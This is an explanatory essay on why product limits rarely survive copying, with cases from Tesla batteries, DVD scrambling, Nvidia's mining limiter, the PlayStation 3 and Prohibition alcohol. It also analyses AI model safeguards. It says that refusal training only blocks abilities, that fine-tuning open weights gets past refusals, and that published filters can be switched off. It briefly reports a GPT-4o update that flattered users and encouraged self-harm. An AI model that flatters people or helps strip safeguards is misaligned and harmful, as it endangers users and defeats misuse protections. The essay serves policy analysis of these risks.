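# Why limits built into technology rarely survive copying, and which AI safety measures do

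## What is a capability cap, and what does it mean for one to survive copying?

Makers often sell a product that could do more than they allow it to do. In June 2016 Tesla introduced the Model S 60, an electric sedan named for its 60 kilowatt-hours of battery capacity. The car had a 75 kilowatt-hour battery that software limited to 60, as Korosec reported in *Tesla Introduces Cheaper Model S Ahead of Model 3 Release* (2016). An owner could later pay for a software update that unlocked the other 15 kilowatt-hours. In January 2017 the price of that update fell from $9,000 to $7,000, according to the electric-car news site Electrek (2017). Owners needed to visit a service center only if they wanted a new badge.

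A capability cap is a deliberate limit on what a product can or will do, set below what its maker could have supplied. Tesla capped the Model S 60 so that it could offer a cheaper car. Other makers cap their products for safety or because a government demands it, and AI developers do it to keep their models from helping with cyberattacks or weapons. Users have removed many caps, and rivals have made others pointless by selling the same ability without the limit, but some have lasted for decades. Whether a cap lasts depends largely on how the maker built it and what other people can copy.

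### Blocked abilities and missing ones

The unused 15 kilowatt-hours were a latent ability, meaning one that is present in the product but blocked by the cap. Tesla had also sold a Model S 60 in 2012, but that car had a physically smaller battery, so no software update could have increased its capacity to match.

How hard a limit is to get past depends on whether the ability is blocked or missing. If it is blocked, a person only has to defeat the lock, and the difficulty of doing that doesn't depend on how hard the ability was to produce. A weak lock on a battery is no harder to defeat because the battery was expensive. If the ability is missing, the person has to buy or build it, so the limit gets stronger as the ability gets harder to produce.

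Blocking still has an advantage, because the maker can later remove the block. When Hurricane Irma approached Florida in September 2017, one owner who was preparing to evacuate asked Tesla for the extra range. Tesla remotely unlocked it for every Model S 60 and Model X 60 in the state that had the larger battery (Korosec, *Why Tesla Was Right to Extend Its Cars’ Battery Life During Irma*, 2017). The upgrade was temporary, and most owners learned of it when they started their cars.

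### Three kinds of copying

"Copying" can mean at least three things here, and a cap may stand up to one of them and collapse under another.

The simplest kind of copying is duplication, which means making another instance of the same product. Each new Model S 60 came with the same battery and the same software limit, so duplication left the cap in place. It also increased the total capacity that owners couldn't use, which would reach 150 megawatt-hours across ten thousand cars.

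People can also pass on a method for removing the limit. If others can use the method at almost no cost once somebody has found it, it is a transferable break. What spreads in this case is a recipe or a small program. The products themselves stay where they are, and capped copies that people already own turn into uncapped ones. (Some breaks don't transfer, and each owner has to repeat the work by hand; that depends on how the cap is built.)

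A rival can also build an equivalent without touching the original product. Every Model S 60 could have stayed locked forever while drivers who wanted more range bought a different car. This is usually the slowest and most expensive kind of copying, because the rival has to pay for the ability itself and not just for a way around the lock. But no lock can prevent it, and neither can leaving the ability out of the original product.

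### Two tests of survival

When is it fair to say that a cap has survived all this? Two tests are useful, and they can give opposite answers.

A cap passes the availability test if nobody can get an uncapped copy without the consent of whoever set the cap. Modified duplicates and rivals' equivalents both count as uncapped copies. Tesla's paid upgrades and its hurricane unlock don't, because Tesla chose to allow them. The usage test measures what share of the technology's actual use stays under the cap. A cap that passes the availability test also passes the usage test, because there can be no uncapped use without uncapped copies, but a cap can pass the usage test and still fail the availability test.

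Suppose a firm sells 100,000 radio transmitters and limits their power in software. One owner writes a program that removes the limit and posts it online for free. Five hundred enthusiasts install it and use their transmitters ten hours a week, while every other owner uses theirs for one. Uncapped use is then 5,000 of the 104,500 total hours a week, so about 95% of use stays capped. The cap completely fails the availability test, because any owner can now remove it, but it does rather well on the usage test.

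Whether that is good depends on the harm. Suppose an overpowered set drowns out the neighbors' radios. This kind of harm grows with the number of people running overpowered sets and the hours they run them, so the cap still prevents most of it. For harms like this, the usage test is the right one, and a cap with a known hole can be well worth having.

Suppose an overpowered set can also jam the frequency that air traffic controllers use to talk to landing aircraft, and that one owner in a thousand, or a hundred people in all, would do this if able. If the 500 who installed the program were a random sample of owners, the chance that they include at least one of the hundred would be 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. With all 100,000 sets uncapped, jamming would be close to certain. So the cap seems to have reduced the risk even here.

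The 500 are not a random sample, because the people who want to jam a control tower have the strongest reason to install the program. If all hundred of them do, the cap hasn't reduced the risk at all, yet the usage figure is still 95%. So where a single misuse could be catastrophic, the availability test is the one that counts, and a high share of capped use is weak evidence of safety.

The first qualification is that availability comes in degrees. A cap that takes a week and a soldering iron to break will stop some of the hundred, while one that takes a click will stop none. It is therefore usually better to ask who can get an uncapped copy, and with how much effort, than to ask only whether one is available. The second is that caps also affect people who never meant any harm. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Anderljung and Hazell warn that restricting a capability may reduce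 legitimate use by more than it reduces misuse. They still think restrictions are warranted when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. Their warning is especially relevant to the usage test, where a cap could hold for 95% of use because it binds everyone except the people it was meant to stop.

### Where an AI model's abilities are

The AI models behind chatbots are neural networks, very large webs of simple calculations. The strength of each connection in the web is a number called a weight, and the weights together determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. They take up 60.8 gibibytes, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the model runs on a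 single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are poor. This stage gives the model its broad knowledge and takes most of the computing. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to running one chip for about 240 years. The finished file fits on a 128-gigabyte memory stick. The gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of copying it is far wider than any in the car business.

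Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. It changes the weights again to make the model good at some task or to change how it responds. Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of these, including requests for illicit advice.

Refusal training mostly blocks an ability without removing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models pick up most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterward. A model that has learned to decline a question about explosives may still hold the answer as a latent ability, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model again to get at it.

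Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning a dangerous ability by keeping the relevant material out of its training data. OpenAI did some of this too, filtering out text on hazardous biosecurity topics before pretraining, so a single model may have some abilities that are blocked and others that it never learned.

A capability can also be only partly absent. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model trained without certain data and tasks related to computer security. Maier describes the results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Moonshot tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving it three attempts at each. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version solved 81.0%. The lost 9.5 points are missing from the model rather than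 blocked, so anyone who wants them back has to train them in. The data removal left the other 81% intact, and Maier is right that the measure is more modest than the company's framing suggests.

### Hosted models, open weights and the missing recall

A developer's control over a cap after launch depends on who holds the weights. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or another provider, and users get answers to their requests but not the weights themselves. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options in between. For example, some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights.

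A company that hosts a model can also impose caps from outside it. The company can screen requests and answers with separate filters, watch for misuse, and close accounts. None of these measures are in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights gets the model without them. Open-weight developers can publish filters alongside their models, but Casper and colleagues note that users can trivially switch them off. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it is copied with them, along with the capabilities it was blocking.

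A developer can also fix a hosted model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, because it can't reach every downloaded copy the way Tesla could reach its cars in Florida. By Casper and colleagues' count, people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI warned in the model card at release that attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

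In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the weights of a language model called WizardLM 2, then took them down a few hours later because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and reuploaded it to Hugging Face and GitHub, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

A takedown can do some good on the usage test, since Bengio and colleagues describe removal from the big hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But it comes too late for the availability test, because motivated users can still find a copy that someone has stored or reposted. The same goes for repairs, because the developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it. Theft would have the same effect as release, except that the developer would have had no chance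 to prepare. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

This makes the time before the weights are released unusually valuable. Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by November 4. They appeared on Hugging Face on November 5, as 问舟 (2026) reported in the Chinese technology article *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. In the twelve days before the weights appeared, the company could still have withdrawn the model or trained it further. The full file takes up about 5.6 terabytes and a compressed version about 1.4, so hardly anyone will run it at home. That limits how many people can use an uncapped copy, but it is not much of an obstacle to a group that can rent servers.

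Developers sometimes defend a release by saying that equivalents already exist. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with other open-weight models. It fine-tuned its own model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology, and found that on most tests at least one existing open model came close without such fine-tuning. If that's correct, the release changed little on the availability test, because people could already download nearly the same thing. Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Those models are stronger, by its account, but their makers can still filter, monitor and withdraw them. A hosted model under its owner's control is not an uncapped copy, so Moonshot's argument is weaker than OpenAI's.

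In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to reach scores that proprietary models have already posted. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Even if a developer keeps its weights secret and its filters work perfectly, most of its model's capabilities can appear within months in a rival's open weights, which nobody can recall.

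## Why can one break undo a limit on every copy?

The general argument comes from the fight over copied music and films, and four Microsoft engineers set it out in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing networks to handing a friend a disc. They made three assumptions:

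1. Some users will be able to get any widely distributed object, such as a song or a program, in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

If all three hold, breaking a lock once defeats it for everyone. The person who breaks it puts an unlocked copy on the network, and everyone else downloads that copy without dealing with the lock. By "widely distributed" the engineers meant sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. They excluded military and industrial secrets, so the argument doesn't imply that keeping secrets is impossible.

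Methods for breaking a limit spread over the same networks. Biddle and colleagues call a protection system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if what someone learns by breaking one copy can be used to break the others. The scrambling on DVDs was weak in this way, and the code that defeated it spread to websites, newsgroups and T-shirts. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, makes the same point about door locks. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, even if the lock is the same model. But someone who finds a flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make a card that opens every room, then publish the software so that people with no skill can do it too.

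How far a break spreads depends on the third assumption. Biddle and colleagues note that even a weak protection system would be highly effective if users shared only within small isolated groups, but even a sophisticated one would be useless if copies could reach everyone instantly. Films were in between in 2002, because most home connections were too slow for them. Copying is now much closer to instant.

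### How the odds grow with the number of copies

Suppose N people hold a copy, and each independently finds a break with probability p. A given holder fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Let p be one in 100,000. With 1,000 holders, P is about 1%. With 100,000 holders it is 63%, and with a million it is over 99.99%. To get P back to 1% with a million holders, a thousand times as many as at first, the maker would have to make p a thousand times smaller, or about one in 100 million.

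*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) applies the same formula to a different problem. Several well-meaning agents can each take some action alone, and each may misjudge whether it is a good idea. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly approving a harmful action, the chance that at least one of four agents goes ahead is about 50%. In both problems, one outlier settles the outcome, so the average member of the group hardly matters.

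The formula assumes that the holders' chances are independent, which they aren't. They are all studying the same design, for one thing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the design has no flaw anyone can find, and that otherwise each holder's chance is one in 50,000. The average is still one in 100,000, but with a million holders P is now only 50%, and selling more copies can't push it higher. So the formula is too pessimistic about a lock that might really be sound. (The maker usually can't tell in advance whether it has one.)

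Cooperation has the opposite effect. One person extracts the software from a device, another spots the flaw, and a third writes the program that exploits it. If none of them could have done it alone, the formula would put the risk at zero.

Skill is also very uneven. Most owners will never try to remove the limit, so selling another 900,000 copies to people like them doesn't make a break more likely. But if a million holders include ten experts who are certain to succeed, the average p is again one in 100,000, and a break is guaranteed. The number of people with both the skill and a reason to try is therefore a better measure of the risk than the number of copies sold.

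Finally, p can change as tools improve. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that AI gives attackers a disproportionate advantage, partly because they can tolerate far more errors than defenders can. An AI tool that fails nine times out of ten is still useful to an attacker who needs one success, but a maker who relies on it to check a lock has a problem if it misses even one flaw.

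### When every owner has to repeat the work

Some breaks don't transfer, so each owner has to spend money or time, or take a risk, to remove the cap. An owner does this only if the gain is worth it. When a break does transfer, removing the cap takes almost no money or time and carries almost no risk for everyone after the first person, so almost anyone who wants it gone can remove it.

Microsoft used this reasoning for the Xbox One game console. It aimed to make modifying a console cost more than ten games, or about $600, according to *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a report by the firmware company 3mdeb on a talk by Microsoft's Tony Chen. Someone who would have copied four games stood to save only $240, so the lock could deter them without being unbreakable.

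A high per-copy cost of breaking a limit, c, protects a product only if the unlocked version is hard to duplicate. It protects a battery well, because stored energy can't be copied, but it does much less for a film. Even if every DVD player needed its own expensive break, one person could pay for it, extract the film and share it with everyone. An open-weight AI model is like the film. If removing its safeguards takes $50,000 of fine-tuning, one group can pay that and post the altered weights, and the next user pays only for the download.

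### The maker moves first

The maker has to finish the lock before selling the product. Anyone who wants to remove it can then study its design for as long as they like, using tools that may not have existed when the maker built it.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tests Fawkes and LowKey, two programs that people can use to slightly alter their photos before posting them online. A facial recognition system that trains on the altered photos is supposed to learn misleading features and then fail to recognize the person in ordinary pictures. But once a company has collected a photo, the user can't change the alteration. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and was ineffective against a recognition model released in March 2021. LowKey came out in January 2021 and failed against a system built on CLIP, an OpenAI image model released the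 same month.

The company training the facial recognition system didn't need to know that photos had been altered to protect people, since it could wait for better models and run them on its old photos. A company that didn't want to wait could run the public tools, such as Fawkes, on other people's pictures and train a model to recognize faces despite the changes. "Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" therefore rejects the idea of an arms race, because a new version of Fawkes does nothing for photos that somebody has already collected.

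Whoever moves last has the advantage here, and that isn't always the same side. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a person has the advantage when they change their appearance to fool a recognition system that was fixed in advance.

A defender who has to move first can still hold out for years. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, said that hackers had opened up every earlier game console to piracy, while the Xbox One and Sony's PS4 had held for close to six years. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, reported that the Xbox One was broken more than a decade after its release, when a hacker named Gaasedelen used two precisely timed voltage disturbances to make the processor skip security steps. Microsoft can't patch the flaw because it is in code built into the chip. That may not matter much to a games company, because the lock only has to last while people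 are still buying the games, but instructions for making a pathogen don't go out of date in the same way.

### What updates and laws change

A maker that can update its system can respond to a break. Anderson (2020), in *Copyright and DRM*, describes this in satellite television, where subscribers put a smartcard in a box to unscramble the picture. In the mid-1990s, pirates could clone a new card within months. The operators responded by broadcasting small programs that gave different results on genuine and pirate cards, which stopped the pirate cards from working. One system could also cut off a compromised card and send new keys to all the others. It arranged the keys in a tree, so the operator had to replace only those on the path above the compromised card. With ten million customers, that took fewer than fifty messages.

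This worked because viewers kept needing new broadcasts. Even so, some hobbyists wrote programs that blocked the shutdown messages from reaching their cards. If a product already contains everything its owner wants, the owner can refuse the update, and some hardware flaws may be impossible to fix with an update.

The main American law against breaking digital locks is section 1201, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It bans getting around a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately bans making or supplying tools to do so, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* explains. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on breaking locks, but only Congress can add exemptions to the ban on tools. So an owner may be allowed to break a lock even though nobody is allowed to supply a tool for it. In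 effect, the ban on tools is meant to stop people from passing on a break, so that each owner has to work it out alone.

The penalties also rise with distribution. Under the statute (U.S. Copyright Office, *Chapter 12*), a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device. Someone who sold 10,000 devices could owe between $2 million and $25 million. A person who breaks the law willfully for profit also risks a fine of up to $500,000 and up to five years in prison for a first offense.

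These threats work best on people who can be found and have something to lose. Biddle and colleagues expected companies to mostly stay legal and police their own networks, whereas the DVD code spread despite the law. The threats are also harder to enforce across borders. Counterfeit television cards were not yet illegal in Ireland in the mid-1990s, and pirates sold them from there by mail order all over Europe. By the middle of 1995 they were costing the British broadcaster Sky 5% of its revenue, according to Anderson. Governments can also change which locks the law protects. Techdirt's *Good News* (2024) reported that Canada relaxed its ban in 2024 so that people could repair their own devices.

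So anti-circumvention law can help a lot with the usage test but only a little with the availability test. It also covers only locks on copyrighted works, so it probably wouldn't protect an AI model's refusals, which usually block answers to questions rather than access to copyrighted works.

### Six conditions to test against the record

If this argument is right, six questions should go a long way toward predicting whether a cap lasts.

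1. Is the ability inside the copy? A break can only release what is there. Software companies tried hiding code in disk sectors marked as faulty and tying programs to particular machines, and hobbyists stripped out the checks. What held up better, in Anderson's account, was keeping some critical code where users couldn't copy it, such as in a plug-in device or on a server.

2. Who controls the device it runs on? Security on a personal computer normally protects the owner from outsiders. A console's owner is the likely attacker, and has the machine at home with unlimited time to probe it. The Xbox One's designers therefore trusted nothing outside the main processor chip, 3mdeb reports, not even the console's own memory. A user who only sends requests to a company's server has far less to work with.

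3. Is a break transferable? It counts as transferable if either the method or the uncapped copy itself can spread at almost no cost.

4. How much skilled demand is there for removing the cap? Microsoft used a single system on the original Xbox to keep out Linux, unlicensed hobby software and pirated games. That gave three groups of attackers the same target, according to XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*. A cap that gets in the way of harmless projects will probably attract more talent than one that only bothers criminals.

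5. Does the product keep needing something from its maker? The maker can withhold new broadcasts, repairs or security fixes from anyone who has removed the cap. Anderson writes that running unlicensed software became a crazy idea for businesses once Microsoft began its regular security patches in 2003.

6. Can a rival supply an uncapped equivalent? Programs that needed a plug-in device lost sales to unprotected ones, as Biddle and colleagues note. A cap can do well on the other five questions and still fail here, and one maker can't fix that alone. It takes an agreement among the suppliers, or a law that binds all of them.

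## Which limits did users remove, and how long did it take?

The chipmaker Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards in February 2021 and dropped the limit in October 2022. In between, the company accidentally undid one version, miners undid the next, and the reason for the limit went away. Nearly every step has a date, so the case is useful to compare with three older ones: DVDs, the PlayStation 3, and industrial alcohol under Prohibition.

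### Nvidia's mining limiter

People buy graphics cards mainly to play video games, but the cards are also good at mining, the repetitive calculation that earned people new coins in the cryptocurrency Ethereum until 2022. As Ethereum's price climbed, miners bought cards faster than Nvidia could supply them. The company announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that its new RTX 3060, on sale from February 25, 2021, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed (hash rate) by about half.

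Nvidia said it wanted the cards to reach gamers, but it also had a financial motive. It was launching a separate line of mining cards, which fetched higher prices (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*). Keeping gaming cards out of mining would also spare Nvidia a glut of used ones when the boom ended.

The limit was in the driver, the software through which a computer operates the card. Nvidia described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in firmware, which accepted only drivers with Nvidia's digital signature, so miners couldn't just write their own. But every card could still run at full speed, and an RTX 3060 without the limit could earn about $5 a day in profit, according to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. If the limit halved that profit, someone with a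 thousand cards would earn about $2,500 more a day by removing it.

Nvidia accidentally undid the first version itself in March, when it released a test driver that was missing part of the limiter. By March 16, 19 days after the launch, the press had confirmed that the driver restored full speed. The cards accepted it because it had a genuine signature. Nvidia took it down, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported that many other sites already had copies, and it had no expiry date. Smith notes that the damage could have been worse, but the driver ran on Windows, industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of the driver's other checks still worked.

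Nvidia couldn't recall the driver, so it changed the cards. From mid-May 2021, new RTX 3060s came with firmware that didn't work with older drivers, including the leaked one. Later that month, the company added the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that their boxes would be labeled "Lite Hash Rate" and that cards people had already bought would keep their full speed.

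This second version did better. On August 15, about three months after this version appeared, an update to the mining program NBMiner raised the limited cards from 50% of full speed to between 68% and 70%, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). For a while after that, miners could use the whole card only by mining two currencies at once. Criminals exploited the demand for something better. One supposed unlocking tool was malware, and the hacking group Lapsus$ threatened to publish a bypass unless Nvidia met its terms.

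In early May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that fully unlocked Nvidia's limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported that an RTX 3080 Ti that had managed 85 to 88 million calculations a second now reached 117 million. *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*, by Cibean, noted that the software worked only on Windows and not on the two newest cards, which had a third version of the limiter. Soon afterward, NiceHash got those cards to 90% of their full mining speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

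A miner who bought a second-version card when it came out could mine at 50% of full speed for roughly three months and at 70% for the next nine, an average of 65% over the year. The limiter therefore cut the card's Ethereum earnings by about a third, which is well below the advertised half but still a lot.

Demand from miners then collapsed. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a way of confirming transactions that needs no mining. Miners had mostly stopped buying cards before the switch, and some were selling theirs. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) found that many cards had halved in price since January. On October 13 Nvidia quietly removed the limiter in a new driver. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* tested the change on an older relative of Ethereum and got a speedup of more than a third, but mining was far from profitable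 even at the higher speed.

Prices suggest that the limiter mattered less in getting cards to gamers than the state of the mining business did. Nvidia never limited the RTX 3090, its top model, yet the card's price fell 61% between August 2021 and August 2022, compared with 60% for the RTX 3070 and 3080, according to the mining-data site Hashrate Index. Still, the limiter only had to last as long as the mining boom, and it nearly did, since miners had the full unlock for about four months before Ethereum mining ended.

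### Scrambled DVDs

The film studios' copy protection lasted longer than Nvidia's, but they had no second version to release when it was broken. They worried about digital copies because, unlike copies of a videotape, these don't degrade. They adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS) in 1996 and began selling DVDs in the United States in early 1997. CSS encrypted the film, and a player needed keys stored on the disc and in the player to decrypt it. Manufacturers could license the technology for a small fee if they agreed to keep it secret and to build players that wouldn't make copies.

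Hundreds of companies took a license, so the secret was inside every player they sold. In late September 1999, a 15-year-old Norwegian, Jon Johansen, and two people he knew only through the internet worked out the scrambling method and its keys by reverse engineering one licensed player. They wrote a program called DeCSS that saved an unscrambled film to a computer's hard drive. These facts come from the court's findings in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), the studios' lawsuit over the program. Johansen's group broke the scrambling a little over two and a half years after DVDs went on sale.

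Experts were not impressed that DVD encryption had lasted so long. Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, called the scheme seriously flawed, with a short key and a mediocre algorithm. Within weeks, Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, showed that the encryption was weak enough to defeat without any player's keys, so it would have made little difference if the studios had stopped supporting the player that Johansen's group studied.

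Johansen told the U.S. District Court that he and another Linux user had wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player yet. The court doubted this because DeCSS ran only on Windows. Johansen explained that Linux couldn't yet read the file system on DVDs, so he had to unscramble the film on Windows first. The court noted that even if this was true, he knew that Windows users could run the program and copy the films. His motive made little difference to the outcome, because once the program was out, people who wanted free films could use it as easily as people who wanted a Linux player.

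Johansen posted DeCSS on his website and announced it on a mailing list. The studios noticed in October and sent letters demanding that sites take it down, and some did. In November the hacker magazine *2600* posted the program and a list of other sites that had it. The studios sued in January 2000 and quickly won an order against posting it, but the magazine responded by linking to more copies elsewhere. The final judgment banned the links too. By then hundreds of sites were offering the program, and the order bound only one publisher.

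Johansen also testified that Norwegian shops were changing DVD players to play discs from all over the world. A technician had to remove that regional limit from each player, whereas DeCSS removed a different limit for everybody after one group had done the work.

The studios kept selling scrambled DVDs. By the time of the judgment, more than five million American households owned players, and more than 4,000 films were out on disc. A new scrambling method wouldn't have worked on those players or protected discs already sold. The studios were still releasing over 40 titles a month, and DVDs were still lucrative. At least in that first year, completely breaking the scrambling didn't stop people from buying films.

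### The PlayStation 3 and Linux

Sony's PlayStation 3, launched in November 2006, ran only software with Sony's digital signature, which blocked copied games and unapproved hobby programs. The exception was an option called OtherOS, which let owners install Linux. A supervising layer of software, the hypervisor, blocked Linux from using some of the hardware, including the 3D graphics.

The lock held for years, and then several attacks came close together:

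- In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without the Linux option.
- In January 2010 George Hotz, already famous for hacking the iPhone, got past the hypervisor. His method was unreliable and needed awkward equipment, and it did not lead to a working hack of the whole system.
- In April 2010 Sony removed Linux from older consoles as well, through an update that owners had to install if they wanted to keep playing online.
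- In August 2010 a company announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let people run copied games and hobby software. Hobbyists soon worked out how it functioned and moved the method to other gadgets.
- In December 2010 the hacking group fail0verflow showed that Sony had made an error when signing software, which allowed outsiders to calculate its secret signing key. Hotz published a key within days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011).

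The first usable break of the PlayStation 3 came three years and nine months after launch. In their Berlin talk, *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail*, members of fail0verflow argued against counting from launch. They said skilled hackers had been content to run Linux on the console, so hardly any of them tried to break it until Sony removed that option. Michael Steil, a guest speaker at the talk, said the break came 12 months after Sony closed the system.

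*Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010) lists 13 devices and gives the time it took to hack 12 of them. Apart from the PlayStation 3, all were hacked within a year, six of the eleven within three months. Steil says the hackers of those eleven wanted to run Linux or homemade programs, and that piracy was a side effect. A member of fail0verflow supported this in the discussion under ReportedlyWorking's *Playstation 3 Code Signing Cracked For Good* (2010), saying he had yet to meet anyone who tried to hack the PlayStation 3 before Sony removed the Linux option and then achieved anything worth mentioning.

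There are good reasons to be careful with this argument. Steil concedes that the first working hack was a commercial product and that piracy seems to have been a key motive for it. As some of his readers pointed out, such a product takes months to develop, so its makers had probably started before Sony removed Linux from the older consoles in April. His table also leaves out a 2006 hack of the Xbox 360's disc drive, made to play copied games. The people making the argument were hackers who disliked piracy, so they had a reason to prefer an explanation that blamed Sony.

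The other main explanation is that the console's outer defenses were good. One participant in the same discussion pointed out that the PlayStation 3 blocked the corrupted saved games that people had used to hack earlier consoles. It also didn't rely on the disc drive for security, which had been a weak point on the Wii and the Xbox 360. People saw how poor the inner layers were only when PSJailbreak got past the outer ones.

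This explains why people who wanted free games got nowhere for years, which Steil's account doesn't, since they had the same reason to attack the console in 2007 as in 2010. But fail0verflow found basic design errors throughout, and those probably wouldn't have stayed hidden for four years if many capable people had been looking. Both explanations are probably partly right, with the outer defenses stopping the pirates and the Linux option keeping away the people who could have got past them. Removing that option probably meant the console was broken sooner, but we can't tell how much sooner from one console. Steil claims that the PlayStation 3 would never have been broken if Linux had stayed, which is a lot to conclude from that evidence.

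At the end of 2010, Sony could correct its signing error and use new keys, but owners could put older software back on their consoles. The same fail0verflow member therefore expected that new keys would not help Sony much.

### Industrial alcohol under Prohibition

From 1906, the US government let makers of paint, fuel and medical supplies use alcohol without paying the tax on drinkable spirits, provided it had been denatured, or made unfit to drink. Most of the roughly 70 recipes for denaturing added methyl alcohol (wood alcohol), which can blind or kill, while others relied on a foul taste. The drinkable alcohol was still in the mixture, which makes this an example of a latent ability.

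When Prohibition began in 1920, industrial alcohol became worth stealing. The Treasury estimated that by the mid-1920s thieves were taking 60 million gallons a year, according to a 2010 Slate article by the science writer Deborah Blum. Criminal syndicates hired chemists to redistill it, paid them far more than the government paid its own, and made it the country's main source of liquor. The first successful purification is hard to date, but the syndicates were clearly purifying alcohol on a huge scale within a few years.

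Even with a known method for removing the poison, someone had to treat every batch of alcohol. Bootleggers often did this badly, because they only needed a drink that didn't kill at once. Of 480,000 gallons seized in New York in 1926, 98% still contained poisonous additives, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?* (2019). Heavy dilution made this less dangerous than it sounds. Customers had no way to check for poison, since wood alcohol tastes like ordinary alcohol.

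The government could change its recipe for every new batch, which the film studios could not do with their discs. It used this ability to add more poison. By mid-1927 the recipes included benzene, mercury salts and a relative of strychnine, and some called for up to 10% methyl alcohol. Officials hoped this would make purification harder and scare people out of drinking. Charles Norris, New York City's chief medical examiner, replied that the government knew it wasn't stopping anyone. He added that the poor suffered most, because the rich could afford better whiskey.

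Writers often say that the policy killed 10,000 people. The Saturday Evening Post traces the number to Edward Behr's book *Prohibition* and says that no one seems to know how he arrived at it. Blum wrote "by some estimates" without saying whose, as Snopes' *Did the U.S. Government Purposely Poison 10,000 Americans During Prohibition?* (2017) also points out. Blum and Behr disagree even about New York City in 1926, where Blum says poisonous alcohol killed 400 people and Behr says 750.

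It is also unclear which deaths to count. About 100 people in New England died in 1919 from whiskey made with stolen wood alcohol, according to the Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States*. That whiskey was not made from denatured drinking alcohol, so counting everyone killed by wood alcohol would overstate the deaths caused by the additives. The harsher recipes can't explain the most famous deaths, at least 31 in New York over Christmas 1926, because the double ration of poison started on January 1, 1927, according to a Chicago Tribune headline listed by Snopes. The older recipes were already deadly. Blum counts another 700 deaths in New York in 1927, so a national total in the thousands is plausible, but the figure of 10,000 is unreliable.

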